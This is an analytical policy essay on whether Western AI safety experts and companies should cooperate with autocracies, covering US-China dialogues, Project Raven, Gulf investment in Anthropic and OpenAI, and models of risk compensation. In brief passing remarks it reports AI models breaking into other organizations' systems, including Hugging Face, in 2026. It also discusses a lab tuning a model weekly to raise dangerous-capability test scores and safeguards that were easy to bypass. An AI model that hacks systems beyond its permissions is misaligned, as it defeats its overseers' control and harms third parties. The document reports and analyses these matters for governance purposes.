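Testers checking whether an AI model could help build a weapon need questions about the difficult steps, because a model that can explain only the easy ones isn't very dangerous. Specialists who know which steps are difficult have to write the questions. Even without the answers, a rival who reads them can learn which steps are difficult and where a weapons program should concentrate its effort.

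The testers then have to find out the most the model can do, since a criminal might be patient and clever. They use elicitation techniques, which get better performance out of a model. One of the best known, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into the instructions of some reasoning models. A technique that testers share to measure a danger can therefore also make the rival's models more capable.

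A laboratory that secretly wanted a model to help with weapons could run the same test every week and keep whatever changes raised the score. If the two sides tested each other's unreleased models, each would also need access to the other's systems and could steal from or damage them.

Some forms of cooperation are safer. Early experiments suggest that testers can run an evaluation in a secure environment without revealing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. The risk of Bessent's plan to exchange best practices depends on which practices are shared. A list of the stages at which companies should test a model would be safer because it is close to a protocol, whereas a collection of the best elicitation techniques would help the other side improve its models.

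The framework's four risks all concern the security of the cooperating states, which leaves out harm to the people who live under them. The suggested test for false or biased content seems harmless to American security, but Chinese regulators already make companies test their chatbots for forbidden political content, and better tests could help them enforce those rules. Bucknall and colleagues also see fewer risks in jointly evaluating systems that monitor AI models than in evaluating the models themselves, but in China a better monitor might identify more dissidents. Anyone using the framework to decide whether to help the interior ministry would need to add a fifth risk, harm to the country's own citizens.

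### Whether contact changed Chinese practice

China's official discussion of AI risk has changed since the first dialogue. In 2024 a think tank under China's industry ministry published voluntary safety commitments, which an initial 17 companies signed. An international group of developers had made its own commitments at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. In 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published their risk framework, and the World AI Conference released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, although Concordia wrote in its newsletter that the plan's implementation was unclear.

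The dialogues may have contributed to all of this. The same subjects came up at the meetings, and people such as Yao could have passed them on. But Chinese companies could have learned about safety frameworks without meeting anyone, because American developers published theirs online. The government also had its own reasons to act, since it wanted to control AI at home and to look responsible abroad, particularly to countries that might buy Chinese technology. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026).

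Other evidence suggests that the meetings had little effect on regulators at first. In 2024, the year the scientists in Beijing recommended red lines, the drafters of China's chatbot standard dropped an instruction to watch for models that could copy themselves or help create weapons. American government tests showed that DeepSeek's safeguards were still very easy to bypass in 2025. This doesn't prove that the dialogues failed, because scientists can persuade one part of a large government while another carries on as before.

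Promises are also weak evidence of safer practice in any country. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks well before their models broke into other organizations' systems in July 2026. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese company delaying a release because of a test its staff had learned about at a dialogue, or companies that attended the dialogues beginning to publish better tests than companies that didn't. Hecker could count the Chinese facilities that American nuclear specialists had helped to secure, whereas the organizers of the AI dialogues can count statements and signatures, which are a much less direct measure of safety.

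### Who gains more

Critics worry that cooperation benefits China more than the United States. American companies are slightly ahead, so they would usually have more to give away in an equal exchange of technical knowledge. American investment has helped Chinese competitors before. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and the laboratory's first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

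However, the Microsoft laboratory also benefited everyone else. In 2015 its researchers introduced residual networks, which made much deeper neural networks practical and greatly advanced the field. Academic contact has also been extensive. Since 2017 American researchers have co-written more AI safety papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country, although they write most of their papers without foreign co-authors.

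American officials now accuse Chinese companies of taking knowledge without any cooperation. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were running "malicious campaigns" of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China called the accusation "groundless". If the accusation is true, it gives Americans a good reason to distrust the companies. It also makes the dialogues look less dangerous, because a company that can collect a rival's answers in bulk gains little from a three-day discussion of red lines.

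Influence may be the more serious concern. Countries often use international standards to help their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies and officials promoted standards that favored them at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. China could then enforce those standards on foreign companies while appearing to follow world trade rules. Bucknall and colleagues consider this an exception and think the most important standards bodies still work well. But protocols are one of the two areas they recommend for cooperation, so Western experts who help write AI standards should check which companies would find each requirement easiest to meet.

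Prestige is harder to trade fairly. When Geoffrey Hinton appears at a Chinese conference, his warnings reach an important audience, but his presence also makes the hosts' proposals for governing AI look more respectable. China used the conference he attended in 2025 to propose a new global organization for AI cooperation, and his presence could help that proposal even if he didn't endorse it.

Former American officials reply that the talks also serve US interests. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She added that without contact, the United States couldn't understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

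This is a strong argument for an American audience, and the nuclear visits support it, since Americans learned a good deal from seeing China's test site. But it is a very poor one for a Chinese audience, because an incident channel works only if each side admits its failures quickly, and Chinese officials will be reluctant to do that if they expect Americans to look for weaknesses to exploit. Scientists who attend the dialogues should therefore decide beforehand what they will tell their own government, and let their Chinese colleagues know.

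### The charge of Cold War tactics

China is also suspicious of talk about AI safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies in an essay to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China in an editorial (Asharq Al-Awsat's *China State Newspaper Blasts Anthropic’s Calls to Slow AI* (2026)). According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the Washington summit that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead.

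The charge has some basis. As Lim and Kok noted, Amodei also warned in the essay that everyone would be in serious danger if China took the lead, so he plainly didn't want a slowdown that would let it pass the United States. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask whether he would still favor one if China were ahead. Beijing has objected to safety measures that would stop it from catching up, as a pause that froze the current ranking would.

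But the charge doesn't explain why Trump, who would direct any American strategy against China, has rejected calls to slow down. He wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The charge also doesn't make the danger less real. The models that hacked Hugging Face were American, and Xi himself has asked for AI to stay under human control.

The scientists' dialogues may be most useful for getting Chinese officials to take warnings seriously. Officials can dismiss a warning from an American company as a trick to protect its lead, but they will find it much harder to dismiss one that Yao has signed. For the same reason, the statements will lose much of their value if either government starts choosing who may sign them.

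## Security contractors and AI companies in the Gulf

Western scientists mostly talk with China about AI safety, while American specialists and companies do business in the Gulf. In the 2010s, former American intelligence staff joined a project in the United Arab Emirates that they were first told was defensive, and ended up spying on journalists and human rights activists. American AI companies now take investment from Gulf state funds, sell AI models there and plan data centers with Gulf partners. Little of this is advice on AI safety, but a safety adviser could easily work in the Gulf under a similar contract or for one of these companies.

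### How Project Raven's task changed

In 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a government contractor in Baltimore, to help run its cyber programs while it built its own version of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. CyberPoint staffed the job, which became known as Project Raven, with more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. Reuters revealed the project in 2019, and *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) combines the Reuters reporting with the later court papers.

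New employees first heard that they would help the UAE defend itself against terrorism. In a second briefing, according to nine former team members, they learned that the real purpose was "offensive", meaning they would break into other people's systems to collect intelligence. The first targets were members of the Islamic State. Later targets also included foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists.

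*Ex-U.S. intel operatives admit hacking American networks for UAE* (Schectman and Bing, 2021) reports that Project Raven eventually had thousands of targets, including the host of a BBC television show and a Yemeni activist who had won a Nobel Prize. UAE security forces later tortured some of the activists it targeted. The spying may not have led to the torture, but a security service that tortures people has an obvious use for their private messages.

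American companies need a license from the State Department to give foreigners military help. CyberPoint's license allowed more than defensive work from the start. It covered the "protection of UAE sovereignty" by collecting information from communications inside and outside the country. A monarchy that regards criticism as a threat could easily decide that spying on an activist protects its sovereignty. The license prohibited the team from targeting Americans but had no equally clear rule to protect Emiratis.

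A safety contract can have the same weakness. If researchers agree to protect the interior ministry's chatbot from "harmful requests", and the contract doesn't list which requests count as harmful, the ministry can later include requests about a banned party without amending the contract.

### Who objected

Some members of the team raised concerns about the new targets and about the American communications the team had begun to collect. According to one report, these included emails of Michelle Obama, then First Lady. The objectors helped write a policy for handling data from Americans, but it offered no protection to Emirati activists, and their colleagues didn't always follow it.

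In late 2015 the team learned that DarkMatter, an Emirati company, would take over the project. Some members left. CyberPoint warned three managers who moved to DarkMatter, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, that they would need a new license. Neither they nor DarkMatter obtained one, and the project became more aggressive. The people most troubled by the work had the strongest reason to leave, so the departures probably removed those most likely to object.

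Former operatives told Reuters that they thought the work was legal because their superiors assured them Washington had approved it. This was partly true while CyberPoint held a license. An adviser who hears the same assurance should ask to read the approval and check that it names their employer, because one company's approval may not cover the next.

Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst who had worked on the project, became a whistleblower and later called investigative journalism "the most significant catalyst" for bringing the matter to light. Van Grack and Folio also credit unhappy employees and public interest groups, who had begun to expose parts of the project by 2017. Outside exposure achieved more than the team's internal policy, but it came years after the first activists became targets.

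### The 2021 settlement

On 14 September 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the three managers had admitted their conduct and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if they kept its terms. The managers agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 and to give up their security clearances, according to CM Trade Law's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68 Million* (2021). SecurityWeek reported that they also had to cut any ties with UAE intelligence and police agencies and help the department with its investigation.

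Prosecutors had charged the men with providing military services without a license and with computer fraud. Neither charge concerned what UAE security forces later did to the activists. If the State Department had licensed DarkMatter's work, prosecutors could not have brought the first charge, regardless of how the work affected Emiratis. American export law protects American secrets and foreign policy, so an adviser can comply with it and still help a government persecute its critics.

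Van Grack and Folio call the agreement extraordinarily lenient and think the case was harder to prosecute than it looked. Some of the worst conduct had reportedly begun at CyberPoint, so the managers could have argued that they were continuing work they believed to be lawful. Many other Americans had done similar work without facing charges. The two lawyers expect later defendants to face harsher treatment because they won't be able to plead ignorance. This argument seems right, though the two sell advice on national security law and so have a reason to emphasize the danger.

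A senior Justice Department official cited the case as an example of treating "human knowledge" as an export. An expert could therefore break the law just by explaining something to a foreign client. Testing whether a ministry's public chatbot gives out recipes for poison would probably not count as a military service, but helping to secure an army's targeting system might.

Two weeks after the settlement, the US House intelligence committee approved a bill on such employment. It would bar former intelligence staff from certain jobs for 30 months after they left the government, then require them to report every year on any work for foreign governments. After the waiting period, their secrets would be less current, and the annual reports would let officials notice when a job changed, as Project Raven did. But the bill covered only people who had worked in American intelligence, so it would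 not impose a waiting period on other engineers who left AI companies for Gulf ministries.

### Gulf money in Anthropic

AI companies need enormous sums for chips and data centers, and Gulf states have a lot to invest. On 20 July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek some of this money. The message leaked within days. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that he estimated the Middle East had $100 billion or more in available capital and said it would be much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without it.

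Amodei accepted that this would enrich "dictators" but wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on."

He was unusually frank about the downside. The argument holds only if Anthropic does enough good at the frontier to outweigh what the investors gain, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does. The argument is also hard to stop using, because frontier development keeps getting more expensive and a company that accepts the argument once will face it again in the next funding round.

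Anthropic's main Gulf investor is MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund that the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 set up in 2024. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). He is also the president's brother and chairs G42.

In February 2026 MGX was negotiating to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). It helped lead the round, which raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. MGX joined another round in May, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund increased its investment in Anthropic in the same round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

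MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November. By 19 November its stake had gained about $20 billion on paper, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). Amodei's prediction that dictators would profit had come true within sixteen months. But Abu Dhabi was already very rich, so the gain probably makes little difference to what its police can afford.

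The investment gives MGX no voting control over Anthropic. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), Anthropic's seven-member Founder LLC, which includes Amodei, holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and any four of its members can decide how to cast them.

An investor can still influence a company that hopes to raise more money from it. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, two of Anthropic's main rivals, and helped lead a $122 billion round for OpenAI. If Anthropic published something that embarrassed Abu Dhabi, MGX could easily put its next billion dollars into those rivals instead. Nobody has shown that MGX has threatened to do this, but Anthropic's managers can see the risk without being told. The public listing should reduce the pressure somewhat by giving Anthropic other ways to raise money.

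MGX also gains respectability. It said its money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", which includes studying how AI models produce their answers. That may well be true, but the statement lets a fund under the UAE's national security adviser present itself as a patron of AI safety. Jones found that Americans thought better of an autocracy that worked on global problems, and such funding might have a similar effect.

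### The charge of a double standard

On 14 May, about two weeks before the news that MGX had joined the $65 billion round, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China. It argues that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that build the best systems will shape the rules for using them. It also gives a reason to fear powerful AI in the hands of any autocrat: rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work.

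The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China and use their lead to set the rules. In the other, Chinese companies have almost caught up, and neither side wants to slow down for safety. Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips, action against companies that copy American models, and more exports of American AI. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when America has a large lead.

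In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, published on 6 June, Biddle (2026) accused Anthropic of a double standard. He pointed out that the paper never mentions that an authoritarian monarchy owns part of the company. He also reported signs that staff at G42 and MGX could use Claude. Anthropic declined to comment.

Part of an answer is in the paper, which focuses on China's Communist Party as the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". China is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded companies near the frontier. A fund does not learn how to build Claude by owning shares. Taking Abu Dhabi's money is therefore consistent with opposing a Chinese lead, if the aim is to influence who builds the most advanced AI.

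But Anthropic also writes that it is concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems" with access to such AI. A Gulf monarchy could buy a model to automate surveillance rather than build one. Anthropic argues elsewhere that elected governments should shape AI's rules because they answer to their people. This argument applies to Abu Dhabi as much as to Beijing, since neither has an elected government.

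The company could have addressed the charge in a paragraph of the May paper by naming its Gulf investors and explaining why it considered their money acceptable. The investments were public, so readers were in a better position than those who read about Libya in 2007 without knowing who had paid the authors. But readers still had good reason to want that information in a paper about authoritarian AI.

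ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* instead criticizes Anthropic for holding its beliefs about China too confidently and ignoring contrary evidence. This criticism also applies to the Gulf, because Amodei justified taking Gulf money by the need to stay at the frontier, and the May paper explains why Anthropic thinks an American lead there is so important. If the paper is wrong about the importance of that lead, the company has less reason to accept money that enriches dictators.

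### Which customers the companies refuse

Anthropic had already refused some business with autocracies. On 4 September 2025 it stopped serving companies controlled by owners in countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. This includes companies in which such owners hold more than 50%. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can force businesses controlled from China to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

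Anthropic was the first major American AI company to announce a rule based on foreign ownership, and its ban on Chinese-controlled companies could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Companies in Russia, North Korea and Iran already couldn't use its commercial services, Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China either.

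Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude.ai* lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan among the countries where Claude.ai is available, so free elections are plainly not Anthropic's test for where to sell. The countries it excludes are mostly adversaries of the United States.

Anthropic won't serve a Singaporean firm that is 60% owned by a Chinese furniture company, even if the firm only wants to use Claude for its accounts. Its ownership rule wouldn't exclude the same firm if G42 owned the 60%. Yet Anthropic said it was worried that a government could make a company cooperate with its intelligence services, and the UAE's national security adviser wouldn't even have to force G42 to cooperate, because he is its chairman.

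There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, since the UAE is an American partner and has no AI company close to overtaking the leaders. But that case concerns alliances and military power, not the safety of Emirati dissidents, who are in the same danger whether or not the police buy their software from a company friendly to the United States.

McKinsey adopted a rule for choosing clients after it was criticized for its work in Saudi Arabia. The rule protects dissidents more directly, because it excludes most work for the police and intelligence services of non-democratic countries. An AI company could combine the two rules by refusing customers controlled by hostile states, as well as interior ministries and security agencies in any autocracy.

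Anthropic's agreement with the government of Rwanda, another non-democratic state, covers health and education. Helping a nurse look up a treatment or a teacher plan a lesson gives the state much less power over its critics than helping the police search messages. Such work can still do harm, since a health ministry holds sensitive records and a school chatbot can teach a political line. The company would need to control who can read the records and who chooses the lessons, which is much easier than controlling a police force.

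### A version of ChatGPT for the UAE

In early 2026, OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express political views consistent with the monarchy's.

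Other outlets repeated the story, including The Decoder in *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, but they relied on Semafor and so don't confirm it independently. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the government would use the special version, but the detail about the political line comes from one unnamed person and describes what the customer wanted. The two sides were still working out the details, so the report is good evidence of a plan but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to the political part.

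Ordinary users in the UAE would still get the global version of ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits content, and to tell users when it did. Telling users is better than omitting content silently, but the content is still censored, and the notice might frighten some people out of asking again.

A government chatbot that repeats the monarchy's opinions would mislead fewer people than a public one, but they would be officials. Jones found that Gulf rulers already hear too little criticism because their advisers are afraid of losing their jobs. A chatbot trained to agree with the ruler will make this problem worse if officials use it to summarize complaints or compare policies.

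Issandr Amrani, a writer on the Arab world, asked why the UAE didn't rely on its own language models, even if they are less advanced (Amrani (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The UAE probably wants ChatGPT because it is better, though the government may also want the prestige of a famous American product. In either case, OpenAI has something the UAE can't easily replace, and it could use this to insist on a version that uses the local dialect but doesn't follow the government's political line.

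### Data centers and Microsoft's stake in G42

Gulf states also have land and energy for data centers, and American companies have both invested there and taken Gulf money. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment deal with G42, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. That September Microsoft, MGX and two American investment firms launched a data center fund that could invest up to $100 billion. In January 2025 MGX joined OpenAI's Stargate Project, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States.

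Microsoft, an American company, is an investor in G42, as MGX is in Anthropic. Microsoft can ask G42 for changes, such as better security. But it also profits when G42 grows, including from any work G42 does for the Emirati state, so it has a financial reason not to examine that work too closely.

The American government encourages these partnerships. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) describes the Gulf states as emerging partners in the physical infrastructure behind AI, and the Baker Institute (2026) attributes the region's role mainly to its natural resources and the capital they bring in. British officials also encouraged contact with Libya, but Woolf held that the LSE still had to judge the risks for itself. AI companies likewise have to judge the risks of Gulf partnerships for themselves.

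OpenAI also has a data center project in the UAE, and it defends its work with foreign governments as a way to spread "democratic AI". The best argument for this work is that an American data center in Abu Dhabi leaves less room for a Chinese one. In its May paper, Anthropic warns that Huawei and Alibaba could fill much of the world with cheap data centers running Chinese models, which would give Beijing influence over the countries that depend on them.

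But this would make the UAE's AI American without giving Emiratis any more say over how their government used it. If OpenAI did train a chatbot to follow the monarchy's political line, "democratic AI" would describe where the software came from much more than how it worked.

A data center gives its host government a good deal of power, because that government controls the electricity, the police who guard the road outside and the courts that hear disputes. OpenAI could withdraw its staff and software but would have to leave the building behind. OpenAI's bargaining power is greatest before construction, when it can still choose another country.

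Washington has more lasting influence because it decides who may buy the best chips. Saudi Arabia secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, and the Commerce Department later licensed it to acquire up to 35,000, according to Phenomenal World (2026). U.S. officials lose some of their influence once the chips arrive, but the host country will want the next generation within a few years and will need another license.

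Anthropic's paper also describes a gap in export licenses. American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, and Chinese companies have reportedly trained models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The same could happen in the Gulf unless the license or the operator's contract specifies who may rent the computers. Anthropic wants to close the gap because it helps China. A rule that named the permitted users could also exclude the host government's own security services, if officials in Washington wanted that.

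### What each side can make the other do

| Relation | What the government gains | What the company or expert gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking money, as Anthropic does from MGX | Profit, prestige and the hope of a hearing | Capital, but no say over the government | The founders' majority of votes |
| Using computing sites, as OpenAI plans to in the UAE | Chips nearby, and physical control of the building | Computing power, and influence until construction begins | American export licenses |
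| Selling access to a model | A useful tool, and a chance to ask for content rules | Revenue, and the power to set terms or suspend the service | The seller's terms and local law |
| Advising on safety, as in the interior ministry example | Skills, findings and a respectable name | Knowledge of how the system fails | The adviser's contract |

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that invests in the AI companies, and the Emirati company that works with OpenAI. He also advises the president on national security. Each of these relationships looks manageable alone, since Anthropic's founders can ignore MGX's votes and OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks its terms, but a company that refused a request from one of his offices would risk its business with the others.

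Gulf funding makes it hard for an AI company's staff to give independent safety advice. Suppose a company with Gulf investors tests the interior ministry's chatbot, and its engineers find that someone has trained it to report users who criticize the ruler. The engineers may want to publish, but their managers will be thinking about next year's funding. Researchers from a university or nonprofit that took no Gulf money would find it easier to publish, if they could get access to the chatbot and their contract allowed it.

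If a company takes the money anyway, the people who negotiate with investors shouldn't decide which test results to release. A board without financial ties to the investor could settle disputes between the negotiators and those who make that decision. The company should also list all its dealings with a government in one place, including shares, data centers, sales and advice. The LSE failed to do this with its Libyan ties.

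Advisers also need a way out if the work changes. When DarkMatter took over Project Raven, its members had an obvious moment to reconsider, and some left. But the target list grew one name at a time, so its expansion gave them no similar moment. Researchers who help the interior ministry could sign a contract that ends automatically if the chatbot gets a new operator or the ministry changes the list of blocked subjects, unless both sides sign again.

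## When making an autocracy's AI safer lowers the total risk

A contract that ends when the job changes can limit the harm an adviser does, but it doesn't show that the adviser should have taken the job. The usual argument for taking it is that an AI accident could hurt people far from the government that caused it, so everyone gains if that government's systems are safer. The argument has four premises:

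1. An AI catastrophe in an autocracy would harm people in other countries.
2. The government will build and deploy its AI with or without foreign help.
3. Foreign help makes an accident less likely.
4. The help adds less harm than it removes.

### When the premises hold

Dangerous technology has crossed borders before. Criminals have stolen and used US government cyberweapons, and pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022). But some accidents mainly hurt the country responsible. When the American military switched rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, aviation accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people.

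An AI agent that breaks into computers is like the cyberweapons, because it can attack any network it can reach. A ministry chatbot that gives bad advice about residence permits is more like the jets. It is still worth fixing, but a foreign adviser can't justify fixing it as self-defense.

We can fairly safely assume that the largest powers will keep building AI. According to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the race between the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, is likely to intensify as they approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual work at least as well as people. This is weaker evidence of what smaller autocracies will do.

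A government that builds a system may decide not to deploy it. Stafford and colleagues noted in 2022 that major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, because a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. If a government is holding back because it fears accidents, an adviser who makes accidents less likely also weakens its reason to hold back.

Testing and repair usually make a system less likely to fail in the ways the testers looked for. However, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023) that such work can create a false sense of security. For example, after the researchers fix the chatbot's forty dangerous answers, the interior ministry might dismiss the staff who read complaints about it. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release.

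### A formula for the total risk

Whether the help adds less harm than it removes depends on how the government responds to it. A simple formula includes that response:

Total risk = chance of deployment × (accident risk + misuse risk)

Accident risk is the chance that the system, once deployed, causes a catastrophe nobody intended. Misuse risk is the chance that someone, possibly the government itself, uses the system to cause one deliberately. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the formula.

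| Situation | Chance of deployment | Accident risk | Misuse risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before help | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| After help, if deployment stays the same | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| After help, if deployment becomes more likely | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.072 |

The help halves the accident risk, which makes the deployed system over a third less dangerous. But the government is now much more willing to deploy it, so the total risk rises slightly. The help lowers the total risk only if the chance of deployment is below the break-even point of 0.070 ÷ 0.09, or about 0.78.

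Nobody could estimate such probabilities precisely enough for the difference between 0.070 and 0.072 to matter. The change in who faces the danger matters more. The overall chance of an accident falls from 0.050 to 0.040, while that of misuse rises from 0.020 to 0.032. If accidents would mostly hurt foreigners and misuse would mostly hurt the government's own citizens, the help has moved risk from foreigners to citizens, and an adviser who counted only dangers that cross borders would consider the help a success.

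Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it, but not safe enough for society to benefit. This gap exists because the developer doesn't bear all the harm from a failure. They suggest licensing, so that a regulator can block the release. In an autocracy, the regulator would probably answer to the same people who want to release the system.

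More effective help can also get a system out of the valley. With deployment at 0.8, the total risk falls below its original level once the accident risk is under 0.0475, so the help has to cut it by only slightly more than half. In practice, though, the adviser wouldn't know how close the system was to that point.

The case for helping is much stronger when the government has already deployed the system. Because the chance of deployment is 1, the same repair lowers the total risk from 0.14 to 0.09. The repair would do more harm than good only if it raised the misuse risk from 0.04 to above 0.09. This favors repairing a chatbot that citizens already use over preparing a new one for release.

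The formula weights every catastrophe equally. If an accident would be ten times as bad as misuse, we can multiply the accident risk by ten, and the help then lowers the total from 0.52 to 0.43. If misuse would be ten times as bad as an accident, we multiply the misuse risk instead, and the help raises the total from 0.25 to 0.36. People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether to help.

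The formula omits the system's benefits, such as better medical advice, and any harm that doesn't depend on deploying it, such as the respectability a ministry gains from the experts' visit or the skills its engineers pick up. It also covers only one government, although one country's decision to deploy may push its rivals to hurry.

### Safety knowledge in a race

Stafford and colleagues model this competition as a race between two states for a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of reaching the next level in each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both states. At the third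 level, the technology is perfectly safe.

A disaster does each state a harm of 1. Without a disaster, the winner of the race suffers no harm, and the loser suffers a harm between 0 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. So even bitter enemies would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but the more they hate losing, the more risk they will take to avoid it.

In this model, making the powerful version safer lowers the chance of disaster each time a state deploys it, but can also lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. Safety researchers call this second effect risk compensation.

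In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, both states can wait, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy their most powerful version. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each attempt safer but the whole race more dangerous. Further cuts would lower the total risk again, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful version.

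For the same reason, safety help is more likely to work between bitter enemies, who may already be deploying their most powerful systems. This fits the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links when relations were very hostile. Still, in the model, more hostility never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

Helping a laggard catch up can make it more careful or more reckless. A state that badly wants to win, and has a decent chance with crude technology, may gamble on it while behind. If it catches up, it can compete just as well with a version it understands better. But a state that is less hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, may not deploy anything until someone helps it catch up. Stafford and colleagues caution against using the model as a general guide to which side to help, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better.

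Some experimental evidence suggests that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. The participants were individuals playing a simplified game, and governments may behave differently. The result also doesn't show whether giving a laggard safety knowledge would lead it to take fewer risks.

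Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially, or focus on making a weaker system safer so that states choose it over a riskier one. An adviser could apply the second suggestion to an army by helping improve software that recommends actions to officers, while refusing to work on weapons that fire without them.

It is unclear how often safety work would backfire. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a related model by Trager, Dafoe and others. People who wear seatbelts may drive a little faster but usually keep most of the safety benefit, whereas competition between AI developers can erode much more of the benefit of safer AI. Modeling Cooperation still considers it "highly unlikely" that a safety improvement would raise the total risk in practice, because that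 would require quite restrictive assumptions.

That is reassuring about accidents, but these models don't include a government that uses the technology against its own citizens. In the illustrative example, accident risk falls even though deployment rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Total risk rises only because the extra deployment brings more misuse. In an autocracy with a high risk of misuse, safety help is therefore more likely to backfire than Modeling Cooperation's judgment suggests.

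### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A government could also trade its knowledge for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) bases such a deal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. In the paper's model of an AI race, the laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested. This reduces accidents because only one state is experimenting. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

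Money wouldn't work as well, because once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

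Whether the deal is possible can depend on how far behind the laggard is. In one example with high stakes, both states prefer the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to win. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. But when ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal.

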